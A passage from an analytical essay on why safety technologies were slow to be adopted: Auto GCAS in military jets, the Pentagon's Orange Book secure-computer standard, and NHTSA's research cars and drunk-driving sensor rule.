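| Skoog, Air Force only | F-16, F-22, F-35 | 62 | 81 | $3.7 billion |
| Skoog, Air Force and Navy | The same, plus F/A-18 | 247 | 283 | $12.7 billion |
| Fabara, Air Force only | F-16 | 10 | 14 | $530 million |

Adding the Navy raises Skoog's projection by 185 lives and 202 aircraft, so naval aviation stood to gain more than the Air Force did.

Skoog also claimed a return of 23 to 1 but did not show the calculation. The ratio implies a cost of about $160 million if it refers to the Air Force savings, or about $550 million if it refers to the savings for both services. Either way, the council's $2.5 million was a small part of the total, though it got the programme started. The estimate also came from the project's manager, who had an interest in its continuing.

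The record since then supports Fabara's projection that the system would save 14 F-16s over the rest of the fleet's life. It had nearly reached that number in about eight years. In 2022 the Air Force credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, put the number of pilots saved in those 12 F-16s at 13 in *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*.

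Lockheed Martin has an interest in a high count, but the Air Force Safety Center has confirmed individual cases. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* (2021) described two from 2020. One pilot lost consciousness at 15,800 feet, and the system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground. The other passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system took over at about 4,000. Both woke during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Safety Center concluded that they could not have prevented a crash on their own. Greater risk-taking is a poor explanation for cases in which the pilot had lost consciousness.

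### Aircraft that still lack it

More than 600 newer F-16s had the system by about 2019. Older Block 30 aircraft have analogue flight controls and need a modified flight control computer before they can use it, according to Norris's *USAF, Lockheed To Test Safety Upgrade For Older F-16s*. Lockheed Martin expected these aircraft to get Auto GCAS in 2020. In 2021 the Safety Center expected work on more than 300 of them to begin in early 2022. It is unclear how many have it now.

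The Navy has been much slower. In 2018 the manager of its F/A-18 Super Hornet programme was ordered to pursue the system after a House committee put a provision about it in a defence bill, according to Defense Daily. The manager said installing it would not be difficult but testing could be expensive, since it is hard to test "that you didn't fly into the ground."

Congress called for safety improvements in the 2019 defence act, but the Navy did little until 2025, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). The Navy then requested $18 million for fiscal year 2026 and acknowledged that automatic ground collision avoidance could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the previous two decades. Its Super Hornets, and the EA-18G Growlers based on them, had only a warning system then. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S.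 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that installation would begin.

The Marine Corps acted sooner on its older Hornets. It had seen Auto GCAS save F-16 pilots, and the Navy and Marines had lost several Hornets between 2010 and 2016, according to Naval Aviation News (2026). The Marine version adds automatic recovery to the existing warning system. Test squadrons finished evaluating it in November 2025, and fielding is due in 2026.

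Airliners do not have the system either. Boeing told Aviation Today (2018) that it had seen no customer interest in such a system and found no economic or safety benefit. The company also objected to the cost of certification and retraining, and wanted pilots to remain in full control during a pull-up.

The Air Force laboratory has also developed a system that prevents both ground and mid-air collisions. It passed flight tests in 2017, but it requires aircraft to exchange their positions, and no suitable encrypted data link was available. Wetsig reported that the laboratory considered the rest of the system ready. More pressure on the services to reduce accidents would not directly provide the link, though it might persuade one of them to pay for it.

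### Why it took thirty years

One common explanation for the delay in adopting Auto GCAS is that nobody was accountable for the accident rate until 2003. Another is that terrain data and computer storage were not yet good enough and pilots did not yet trust the system enough. The dates support each explanation for a different part of the thirty years.

Until 1998 the technology was clearly an obstacle to adoption. The first version had no terrain map, and NLR noted that data storage in the 1980s was inadequate for operational aircraft. The team established the nuisance limit only in 1997 and first flew a full system in 1998. If the Air Force had bought an early version, pilots might well have turned it off. But lack of money probably slowed the technical work too. The 1997 tests mainly required a fighter, some pilots and suitable terrain, so a better-funded team could perhaps have done them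 years earlier.

Technical obstacles are a weaker explanation for the delay between the 2001 demonstrations and the council's investment in 2006–07. The full system had flown, and test pilots had accepted its basic approach. Engineers still had to adapt it to production aircraft, and NASA later improved the way it stored terrain data so that it could work on the F-22. But most of this work happened after the council provided money, so the need for it does not explain why nobody had paid for it earlier.

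Development, testing and installation took the remaining seven or eight years. That is a long time for a safeguard that had already flown, though less than GAO's average of over 12 years for major weapon programmes. A lack of accountability can therefore explain perhaps five to eight of the thirty years, depending on whether the system was ready in 1998 or only after the later demonstrations.

Before 2003, the services already had the main responsibility for preventing accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Aviation Safety* (2003), but there was no agreement on what accident rate was acceptable. Rumsfeld's order added a numerical target and a deadline, and the new council could press for safeguards from outside the services. Even then, the council did not put money into Auto GCAS for about three years. The history cannot show whether the order would have been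 enough without the business case and the $2.5 million.

The Navy's experience suggests that it would not have been. The same order applied to the Navy, which had more to gain by Skoog's estimate, and from 2014 it could see the system working on Air Force jets. Its aircraft needed a different design, which may explain some of the further delay, but its programme manager had said that installation would not be difficult. The Air Force probably moved first partly because the council's money went to an F-16 project led by the Air Force's laboratory. That gave the Air Force a tested system for an aircraft it already flew, while the Navy still had to pay for its own version.

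## Secure computers: a security standard without enough purchases behind it

The Pentagon paid for the work that brought Auto GCAS into service, but it tried to get manufacturers to pay for developing secure computers. In 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, soon called the Orange Book after its cover, and offered to test companies' products against these criteria for free. Officials expected companies to build highly secure systems because government and business would want them. Few customers bought such systems, and only four of the 76 evaluations completed by 1998 ended in the top rating.

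### From paid prototypes to a published standard

The problem began in the 1960s with time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. The armed forces had protected secrets by keeping computers in locked vaults. If people with different security clearances shared a machine, its operating system had to keep secrets from users not cleared to see them, and no commercial system could do that reliably. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally flew secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to handle both on computers that staff without clearances also used. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of secure shared systems cost the service $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research programme (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*).

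The Pentagon had already paid for one prototype, ADEPT-50, which ran at a military command centre. Schaefer, who worked on it, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its security rules frustrated people there. A new file took on the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those files could open it, which often meant only the author. An Air Force review in 1969 found the system too limited and risky, and several projects that had planned to use it wound down.

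The Air Force then backed a "security kernel", a small core of the operating system that checks every attempt to read or change data. The kernel had to be simple enough for experts to analyse completely. Project Guardian set out to rebuild the Multics operating system around one, but Air Force headquarters never fully funded it. Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that some senior officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The project collapsed in 1976. ARPA (now DARPA) later supported at least four more secure systems, but government research contractors built them, and nobody had worked out how to get the results into commercial products.

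The 1972 panel had assumed that the government would finish the research, write a specification and invite bids. By the late 1970s, officials thought they could not afford to develop secure software that way. Stephen Walker, who ran computer security work at the Pentagon, led a change of strategy. Under the resulting bargain, which Ware (1997) dates to late 1980 in *New vistas on info-system security*, companies would develop secure systems at their own expense, the government would evaluate them at no charge, and agencies could buy the successful ones without further checks. Ware does not mention any promise that agencies would buy them.

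Ware had also chaired the Pentagon's first major study of computer security. In *Computer Security Policy Issues* (Ware, 1987), he asked whether companies could sell the products abroad, whether testing would take longer than a product's life on the market, and whether businesses faced the same threats as the military. The people who made the bargain had not treated these issues as central, and all of them later caused trouble.

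### The classes, from D to A1

The Pentagon revised the Orange Book in 1985. It has seven classes, and each includes the requirements of the classes below it. The counts in the table come from Lipner's history and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal or no protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control who else has access to their files | 1 |
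| C2 | Individual logins, records of security events, and removal of leftover data | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, with access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that it does | 4 |

The largest change in what users could do came at B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system labels programs and files by classification and uses the labels to control access. A program running at the Secret level can read an unclassified file but cannot write to one. The write restriction prevents a malicious program from copying secrets into a file that anyone can open, even if someone with the right clearance runs the program by mistake.

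For A1, the developer had to write the security policy and the top-level design in a mathematical language, then prove with government-approved software that the design obeyed the policy. The developer also had to show that the program code matched the design, and look for "covert channels", ways to leak information through shared parts of the machine. For example, a program with access to secrets could keep the processor busy for varying lengths of time, and an unclassified program could read the delays as a code. Designers could not eliminate these channels entirely, so they tried to make them very slow.

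The mathematical proof covered the design but not the code. Early planners had wanted a further class, A2, that also required proof of the code, but the tools were too weak. By one estimate from the early 1980s, a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and fewer than 200 such specialists existed. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would have taken one person about 8,000 to 25,000 working days. Two leading experts on automated proof, Boyer and Moore, called proof of the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, defended it, arguing that proving the code correct is pointless if the design is wrong.

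### Slow evaluations and ordinary purchases

The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), ran the evaluations. By 1990 it was completing about five a year, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*. Companies took about three to six years to develop and release a product. Evaluation tended to come late in that period, and ratings often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. Many evaluators had little experience of complex systems. A member of the centre's staff told the National Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, spent five years in evaluation before getting its A1 rating in 1991.

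Companies also found it hard to predict what evaluators would want. In 1988 one contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as anything "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A 1982 draft of the standard had given IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframes, as a likely example of C2, but evaluators rated it C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the computer too much, although a competing product did it and passed. Evaluators also began to ask for detailed design documents even at C2 and B1, so companies paid people to write documents that their own programmers did not use.

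Government agencies kept buying unrated products. The National Academies' committee examined a small sample of 30 requests for proposals from 1989. Only 13 cited the government's security standards, and three of those were defence requests that did not name an Orange Book class. Five of the 30 had no security requirements at all. The committee concluded that companies' lack of rated products had not noticeably hurt their sales.

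Even an interested buyer might not wait for an official evaluation. Twenty years after asking for a computer that could handle secrets safely, the Air Force chose a new Sybase database for the Military Airlift Command's planning system. Sybase had spent five years designing the database to meet B1, but the evaluation centre had not finished its criteria for databases. The Air Force expected to use the database for a year before receiving any official opinion on its security.

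### What "C2 by '92" required

The Orange Book expected companies to get their existing products rated C2, then move quickly to the higher classes. By 1990 few had done so. The evaluation centre had already adopted a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92".

The rule behind the slogan was the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by NTISSC, the government committee on information security. It required executive-branch agencies and their contractors to provide C2 protection within five years on any shared system that held classified or sensitive information, unless every user was authorized to see all of it. C2 protection meant identifying each user, recording security events, limiting users to the information they were authorized to see, and preventing them from recovering other people's leftover data.

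An agency could grant itself an exception if better security would be too costly, technically unsound or likely to delay its operations. The agency's own approving official had to give the reasons in writing and describe other remedies. Department heads had to ensure "continuous progress" towards removing the need for the exception. But the policy set no expiry date for exceptions, and agencies did not have to report them to the committee or to the NSA. The official who approved an exception worked for the agency that would save money by it, and the same problem can arise with waivers in AI purchasing.

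The Department of Defense's own version, *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988), was stricter in some ways. Purchase specifications had to state the required level of trust, and officials had to review exceptions whenever they renewed a system's approval, at least every three years. But an office could substitute locked rooms or administrative controls if its approving official thought them good enough. Personal computers that could not support internal security controls were exempt from the C2 deadline, although everyone using such a machine was supposed to have clearance for everything on it. This exemption became more important as personal computers replaced shared ones.

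Both rules required C2 features, but neither clearly required a product that had passed a C2 evaluation. So an agency could meet the deadline with an unevaluated system by relying on the seller's assurance or its own judgement.

It is unclear how many agencies complied. The National Academies reported that the policy was widely believed to have stimulated production of C2 systems, and Lipner agrees that it seems to have worked, but neither gives a compliance rate. Companies completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. The busiest year for evaluations of all classes was 1994, two years after the deadline, so presumably many agencies used unrated systems, relied on exceptions or were late. Before the deadline, the Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from a purchase of personal computers because no suitable ones were available.

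Compliance later became almost automatic because most large companies had their standard operating systems rated C2. Lipner writes that agencies then found it hard to buy an unrated system. But a rating applied only to the configuration the evaluators had examined. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT in 1996 was valid only for computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled. An agency that bought Windows NT for an office network therefore got C2 features without the rating's assurance.

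### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, a large American computer maker, spent nine years on an A1 system and then cancelled it before sale. Its VAX security kernel would have let people with different clearances share a single VAX computer. Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Full trials at outside sites began in late 1989 and went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

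Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990. He later told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there were too few customers and that cancelling made more business sense than "living with an unprofitable offering". By then, the computer the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models. To save time, the team had also left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect office computers, and potential users had complained. Digital could have fixed both problems, but Lipner did not expect sales to repay the cost. He said the company was about to offer a time-sharing system in "a world that had largely moved to work stations".

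Export controls also reduced the potential market. A company needed State Department approval for each foreign sale of a B3 or A1 system, and Lipner thought this would hinder sales even to close NATO allies. The National Academies found that the government had granted every application for such exports in the previous three years, about 15 a year. Delay and uncertainty therefore probably did more harm than refusals, and they may have been enough to put off a customer who could buy an ordinary computer at once.

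Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough buyers. Lipner had an obvious interest in defending his decision, but other companies had similar experiences. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to be rated A1, sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to the market for a B3 system, so the company settled for B3. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and gave it to a security firm rather than keep marketing it.

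### LOCK, which became a mail guard

The NSA's evaluation centre began LOCK in 1987 to build a general-purpose system that would meet or exceed A1. Honeywell won the contract, and its team later became a separate firm, Secure Computing. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) puts the cost of the work up to 1992 at about $23 million. Smith worked on the project and later analysed its labour records.

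Those records show in unusual detail how much labour assurance required. The formal specifications, proofs and related checks added 58 percent to the labour on the security-critical software. All the high-assurance work, including the extra checks on encryption, added 26 percent to the labour for the whole system. Roger Schell, a founder of the Air Force's kernel research, disputed the figures. He told Smith that other A1 projects' costs had been very different and that LOCK had not followed the process correctly. Smith disagreed and noted that Schell had no documents to support the comparison.

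The formal methods worked well for their intended purpose, finding 68 percent of the flaws in the mechanism that kept classification levels apart. But in a 90-day study of a later version of the system, that mechanism contained only 12 percent of all the flaws found. The first version, despite its proofs, was too unreliable for serious use.

By the time LOCK was finished, military offices were buying ordinary personal computers and running a separate network for each classification level. They moved data between the networks on disks and tapes. LOCK had become "a solution looking for a problem", in Smith's words. For about $9 million more, its developers turned it into the Standard Mail Guard, a machine that passed email between secret and unclassified networks. Half of the development effort went into making LOCK faster and more reliable. The guard's own software had to bypass the rules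 that the team had proved correct, so the proofs at first gave little evidence of whether the guard was secure.

The first guard went into service in 1994 without an A1 rating. Smith (2013) recalls in *TCSEC* that the developers had expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation, since LOCK was its project, but the agency was not set up to do so. The NSA accepted the guard anyway, based on the team's documents and tests. Military command centres reportedly still had guards in about 2007, so the government got years of use from the safeguard. Secure Computing also used the underlying design in a commercial firewall, but LOCK never became the general-purpose secure computer that the NSA had paid for.

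### How low sales raise the price

A secure system is expensive to design and evaluate, and the seller has to recover that cost from however many units it sells. The lowest price that covers its costs is:

price per unit = v + F/n

Here F is the fixed cost of design and evaluation, v is the cost of producing each unit, and n is the number sold. Suppose F is $40 million and v is $5,000. If the company sells 500 units, the price of each must cover $80,000 of the fixed cost, so the price is $85,000. If it sells 50,000, the price of each must cover only $800 of the fixed cost, so the price is $5,800.

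These values are illustrative, but LOCK and the mail guard together cost about $32 million. Spread over 500 units, that would add $64,000 to the price of each. At SCOMP's level of sales, it would add more than $1 million to each.

The formula also shows why slow evaluation did so much damage. A delay raises F because the company must keep paying its security staff, and lowers n because the product has less time on the market before something better replaces it.

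Waivers also reduce the number of buyers. If 100 of the 500 buyers get waivers, the price for the other 400 rises from $85,000 to $105,000. The next agency then has a stronger case that the system costs too much, which is one of the grounds for a waiver. In the larger market, waivers for one-fifth of buyers would raise the price only from $5,800 to $6,000. A rule that allows waivers for cost is therefore most likely to break down when the safeguard has few buyers to begin with.

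MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in the market for secure computers. Secure products were expensive and out of date, so buyers chose ordinary ones, and the small market kept prices high. One interviewee recalled that agencies would ask for strong security, but the requirements would then be "waived, watered down".

The NSA did better with a secure telephone, the STU-III. It involved manufacturers in the design, and three of them had products ready less than three years after the contract award, though years of research had come first. The price of a secure phone fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000. In 1990 the Pentagon bought several thousand, mostly to lend to its contractors, because a secure phone is useful only if the person at the other end has one too. Competition and better technology probably explain part of the price drop, but the government was also committed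 to buying the phones, and they did a familiar job.

### Why the higher classes failed

Better enforcement of the existing rules would have done little for A1, the Orange Book's highest class. "C2 by '92" required nothing above C2. The Pentagon's directive called for more where a risk assessment showed a need, but it left the timetable to be settled system by system. To get agencies to buy A1 systems they did not want, the government would have needed a new rule and a reason to impose it. Weak enforcement is still one explanation for the failure of the higher classes, and it fits the evidence that agencies asked for security and then bought whatever was available.

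A second explanation is that the standard was designed for military secrecy. Its higher classes dealt mainly with keeping information from people who lacked clearance. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records, and most businesses had no system of clearances. The National Academies listed typical cases of computer abuse in companies, such as an employee who lowered certain customers' bills for a fee. These people were using access they legitimately had, so classification labels would not have stopped them. Ware wondered in 1987 whether it had been fair to ask an intelligence agency to deal with business.

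Even military users had trouble with the rules. According to Lipner, the Naval Research Laboratory ran an experiment with military email and found that a system following the standard's underlying model was almost unusable. People at the Pentagon had run into similar problems with ADEPT-50 well before the standard existed.

The third explanation, that networks and personal computers made the standard obsolete, accounts for much of what happened to the later cases, LOCK and the VAX kernel, which both began as time-sharing systems. It is less convincing for SCOMP, which got its rating in 1985, when large shared computers were still common. The slow process also contributed to the obsolescence, because a VAX kernel that had gone on sale in 1985 would have had several years to find customers.

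The mismatch with what customers wanted was probably the most important cause, because it limited sales from the beginning. Long development and evaluation then made the products late and expensive. Lipner doubts that the government was ever a large enough market to change how companies built their main products. If the government had committed to buying thousands of A1 systems, the price might have come down, as it did with the telephones, but agencies would then have owned thousands of computers that their staff found hard to use.

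### What C2 achieved

C2 did better because companies could add its features to products they already sold. They could spread the cost over every customer, including businesses that had never heard of the Orange Book. In the formula, n was the whole market for the operating system. Government buyers did not have to choose between a secure product and an up-to-date one.

The features of C2 are now common in ordinary operating systems. In 1980 most commercial computers had no security features, according to the National Academies, but by 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files. Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added such features without the standard. Time-sharing and networks gave customers their own reasons to want them, so the standard may only have sped up the change.

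The ratings may also have added little safety. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products held up no better under attack than others. By then an international scheme, the Common Criteria, was replacing the Orange Book. In 2014 the American body that runs the scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost, and it now tests only specific features.

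## Safety cars and alcohol sensors: research that carmakers were not required to use

Since 1966 American regulators have been able to require a safety feature in every new car, a power the Pentagon lacked over computer makers. A company that fits a required feature therefore does not lose customers to rivals that leave it out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now holds this power, also pays for research, but it has had trouble turning the results into requirements. In the 1970s it paid for cars that protected people in severe crashes, and carmakers were free to ignore them. Since 2008 it has helped develop sensors that would stop drunk people from driving. Congress ordered a rule on such technology in 2021, but NHTSA has yet to propose one.

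### The Experimental Safety Vehicle

The first federal car safety standards mostly required what good carmakers already did. Rothberg describes them as cheap and easy to meet. Even so, GAO estimated that the standards introduced up to 1970 may have saved about 28,230 lives by 1974, though it found no important further improvement from those added for 1971 to 1973 models.

To go beyond existing practice, the government needed evidence that better protection was feasible. It began the Experimental Safety Vehicle programme in 1968 with three design studies. The programme was meant to demonstrate advanced safety in complete cars, interest the public, provide results for new standards and encourage carmakers to do more of their own research.

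In 1970 and 1971 the Department of Transportation hired four companies to build family sedans. Fairchild-Hiller, an aircraft maker, competed with American Machine and Foundry for a follow-up contract to build more cars, but neither had its own range of cars in which to use the results. General Motors and Ford did not compete. Each worked for a fee of one dollar, which probably gave the government little influence over what they did afterwards.

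The department had an outside firm test the prototypes (Stahler, 1973, *ESV Test Methodology and Results*). All four met or exceeded the standards NHTSA had issued or proposed by mid-1970, and they protected occupants especially well in crashes. They were also very heavy. Jalopnik's *How The U.S. Government Killed The Safest Car Ever Built* describes sedans of more than 5,000 pounds with huge bumpers and periscopes on the roof. General Motors put a padded vinyl structure in front of the back seat to cushion passengers in a crash.

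In June 1973 the department cancelled its plans for more family sedans because Americans were turning to smaller cars, a decision that dismayed the contractors. By then the department had spent $14.6 million developing and testing the prototypes. A separate evaluation later that year cost $56,000, about 0.4 percent as much.

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed NHTSA's research the following year in *Improvements Needed in Planning and Using Motor Vehicle Safety Research* (1974). According to Rothberg, GAO considered it the programme's great failure that NHTSA had not used the results to write or improve standards. It gave four reasons:

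1. NHTSA's research office never worked out which of the prototypes' achievements could go into a standard. It checked whether the cars met their specifications, then refined the specifications for the next batch of cars.
2. NHTSA had no coordinated plan that set out the research each standard would need, and no efficient way of keeping such a plan up to date.
3. Many years passed between the end of a research project and the writing of a standard.
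4. The prototypes were large sedans, and buyers moved quickly to compact cars.

The change in the market was partly bad luck, and some of what the programme learned was still useful. For example, the prototypes also had better protection against fuel fires, which should not depend much on car size. NHTSA could have done something about the other three problems.

The prototypes' weight may have mattered more than the list suggests. A federal standard has to be practicable for ordinary manufacturers, and a sedan of more than 5,000 pounds that protects its passengers is weak evidence that a compact car could do the same.

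### The Minicars research car

NHTSA started again in January 1974 with the Research Safety Vehicle programme, which aimed at standards for the 1980s. It called for a smaller car suitable for mass production and took account of fuel, materials and cost. In 1976, Rothberg thought NHTSA had planned this programme much more carefully than its earlier effort.

Two engineering firms, Calspan and Minicars, shared a contract that grew to $30 million, according to Jalopnik. Calspan modified French-built Simcas that Chrysler had donated. Minicars designed a new four-seat car meant to protect all its occupants in a front or side crash at 50 mph and still use little fuel.

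Minicars built 14 of these cars. Their plastic-composite fronts could take a 10 mph bump without damage, and they got about 32 miles per gallon. The most advanced version had tyres that could run flat, anti-lock brakes linked to a radar that sensed an approaching crash, and dual-stage air bags, which inflate with more or less force depending on how severe the crash is.

Test crashes suggested that people would suffer only minimal injuries in most crashes at up to 50 mph. The energy a car has to absorb rises with the square of its speed, so a crash at 50 mph involves about twice the energy of one at 35 mph, the speed NHTSA still used for its frontal crash ratings some thirty years later. NHTSA officials claimed that the technology would save thousands of lives a year if it became standard.

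The car was still far from being a product. It had gullwing doors, which were unreliable at the time, and no front seat belts. Only 13 percent of Americans wore belts in 1980, and the team wanted to show that its air bags could protect people who did not.

From 1979, NHTSA showed the car at motor shows and county fairs, hoping to convince American carmakers that safety could sell. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, helped with a television advertisement in which the actor Lorne Greene praised the car and told viewers, "You can't buy it." About 10,000 people called NHTSA to say they approved. But a phone call cost them very little, so the calls are weak evidence of what they would have paid for such a car.

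Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA, was planning another generation of research cars when the Reagan administration ended the work in January 1981. NHTSA later sent its remaining cars to be destroyed, even though the Smithsonian wanted one. In July 1991 the show car hit a barrier at 50 mph with its air bags switched off and no dummies inside. Two cars survived because Minicars had kept them in its workshop. Jerry Curry, then head of NHTSA, said the cars were obsolete and that anyone who could learn from them had already done so. Don Friedman, who had managed the project at Minicars, thought the agency was deliberately destroying evidence that carmakers could do much better. The destruction came ten years after the programme ended, so it does not explain why carmakers had not already adopted the technology.

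### Which features reached buyers

Many of the car's features eventually went on sale. Anti-lock brakes and air bags became standard on European cars first. Japanese carmakers introduced the first crash-sensing brakes in 2003, nearly 25 years after the Minicars car had them. American regulators issued a rule requiring automatic braking only in 2024. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

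The programme probably deserves little credit for this. Air bags were older than the research car, and in 1976 Rothberg was already describing a design that released more gas in a severe crash. The long dispute over whether to require air bags was largely separate from the research cars. Friedman, who had every reason to claim more for the car, told Jalopnik that he did not think it "had much influence in its time".

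The programmes may have had some influence that is hard to trace. Governments and companies had been meeting at international safety-vehicle conferences since 1971, and engineers could have taken ideas home from them. The research may have sped up adoption by a few years, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Sensors for drunk drivers

In 2008 NHTSA and the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit that represents carmakers, began the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety. Drunk driving remains one of the largest causes of death on American roads. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level at or above 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in most states. That was about 30 percent of all road deaths.

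The programme has worked on two sensors. One samples the air in the car and has to distinguish the driver's breath from a drunk passenger's. The other sits in a part the driver touches, such as the steering wheel or gear shift, and measures alcohol under the skin. It uses tissue spectroscopy, shining light into the skin and analysing the light that comes back.

Both sensors are meant to be "passive", meaning they work without the driver doing anything special. The ignition interlocks that many states require for convicted drunk drivers are not passive, because the driver has to blow into them before the car will start. NHTSA considers interlocks proven for those drivers. A passive sensor is harder to build, but sober drivers would probably tolerate it better, given how drivers reacted to seat-belt interlocks in the 1970s.

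The programme is producing a reference design that carmakers and suppliers may choose to license. Its expected dates have slipped. In late 2023 its scientists expected both sensors to be ready for wide use by 2025, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds' Proposed Impaired Driving Rule Is a Bigger Deal Than You Think* (2023). A year later, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) said that only the breath sensor would be available to license by the end of 2025, and that fitting it into cars would take another 18 to 24 months. In February 2026 neither sensor was ready for cars on sale to the public. A version that needs a breath directed at it was on trial in some state-owned vehicles, and the developers were using the data to make it passive. NHTSA's two reports do not give the programme's total cost.

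### A deadline without a rule

Congress had already ordered carmakers to use this kind of technology, but the order would take effect only after NHTSA wrote the rule. The order is part of the 2021 infrastructure law and is known as the HALT Drunk Driving Act. It commemorates the Abbas family, five of whom died in January 2019 when a drunk driver hit their car.

The law gave NHTSA until 15 November 2024 to issue a final standard requiring new passenger vehicles to have technology that passively detects a drunk or impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Carmakers would not have to use the government's sensors, since a camera that tracks the driver's eyes could also qualify if it worked well enough. The law allows an extension of up to three years if a standard cannot meet the general requirements of the 1966 safety act, and it requires NHTSA to explain the delay to Congress every year.

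NHTSA's only formal step so far has been a January 2024 notice asking the public for information. Its February 2026 report gives no date for a proposed rule. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column hostile to the law, reported that there was still no proposal in late October. According to Carrier Management (2026), even supporters did not expect a decision before 2027, and carmakers would then have two to three more years to install the technology.

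Long delays are normal at NHTSA. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) reports that between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules. By 2022 NHTSA had issued six, all late. Its staff then fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The missed deadline for alcohol sensors suggests that a deadline from Congress puts only limited pressure on NHTSA, but it is poor evidence that regulators are especially hostile to the sensors.

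### How often a sensor could be wrong

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, so even a rare error would affect many people. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, told NHTSA that a false positive on 1 in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers every day. With the estimated number of trips, that rate would produce about 62,000 false positives a day.

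Drunk trips are also a very small share of all trips. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million drunk trips in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. The table combines these figures and assumes that the sensor catches every drunk driver.

| False positives per sober trip | Sober trips wrongly stopped each year | Share of all stops that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 64 percent |
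| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 15 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 2 percent |

If a sensor were right 99.9 percent of the time, most of the drivers it stopped would be within the law. NHTSA estimates that a sensor this accurate would make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, which is lower than the table's estimate, but it doesn't show its calculation. The table probably overstates the problem because it treats every sober trip as equally likely to set off the sensor. A good sensor should rarely mistake someone who has drunk nothing for someone at the legal limit. Most errors would presumably involve drivers slightly under the limit, where NHTSA reports that current technology has an unacceptably high error rate.

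These errors have to be weighed against the lives the technology could save, which the insurers' institute estimates at more than 10,000 a year once every car has it. At the carmakers' rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 2,300 wrongful stops for each life saved. Whether that is acceptable depends a great deal on what happens to the drivers who are stopped. They would lose very little if they could take a second test two minutes later, but they could be in danger if they were stranded in a snowstorm.

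NHTSA has not decided how accurate an alcohol sensor must be or what the car should do when it detects alcohol. The agency knows of no technology that is claimed to be close to 99.9 percent accurate. A system that detects alcohol before the car moves can keep it from starting, but if it detects alcohol on a motorway, stopping the car in its lane could cause a crash.

The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) states that anti-drunk-driving technology "already exists today". Prototypes do exist, but NHTSA examined 331 technologies in one review and found no product on the market that could detect alcohol impairment while someone was driving. NHTSA has the stronger case on whether the technology is ready, but this does not explain why preparing a rule has taken so long.

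### The missing test

Even a very accurate sensor would not be enough for NHTSA to issue a rule. The 1966 act requires each standard to include an objective test, so that a manufacturer can know in advance whether its car will pass. NHTSA cannot get identical results by testing thousands of cars with drunk people, so it needs a device that produces breath with the same alcohol level every time.

In December 2024, sixteen years after the sensor programme began, NHTSA was still developing such a device. By February 2026 it had a prototype that could imitate a drunk person's breath but had not yet validated it. The agency was still exploring how to build an equivalent for touch sensors.

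NHTSA also needs to find out how conditions inside a real vehicle affect the measurements, but it cannot do this properly because no production car has a breath or touch sensor. Carmakers have little reason to install one before they know what the rule will require.

### The "kill switch" dispute

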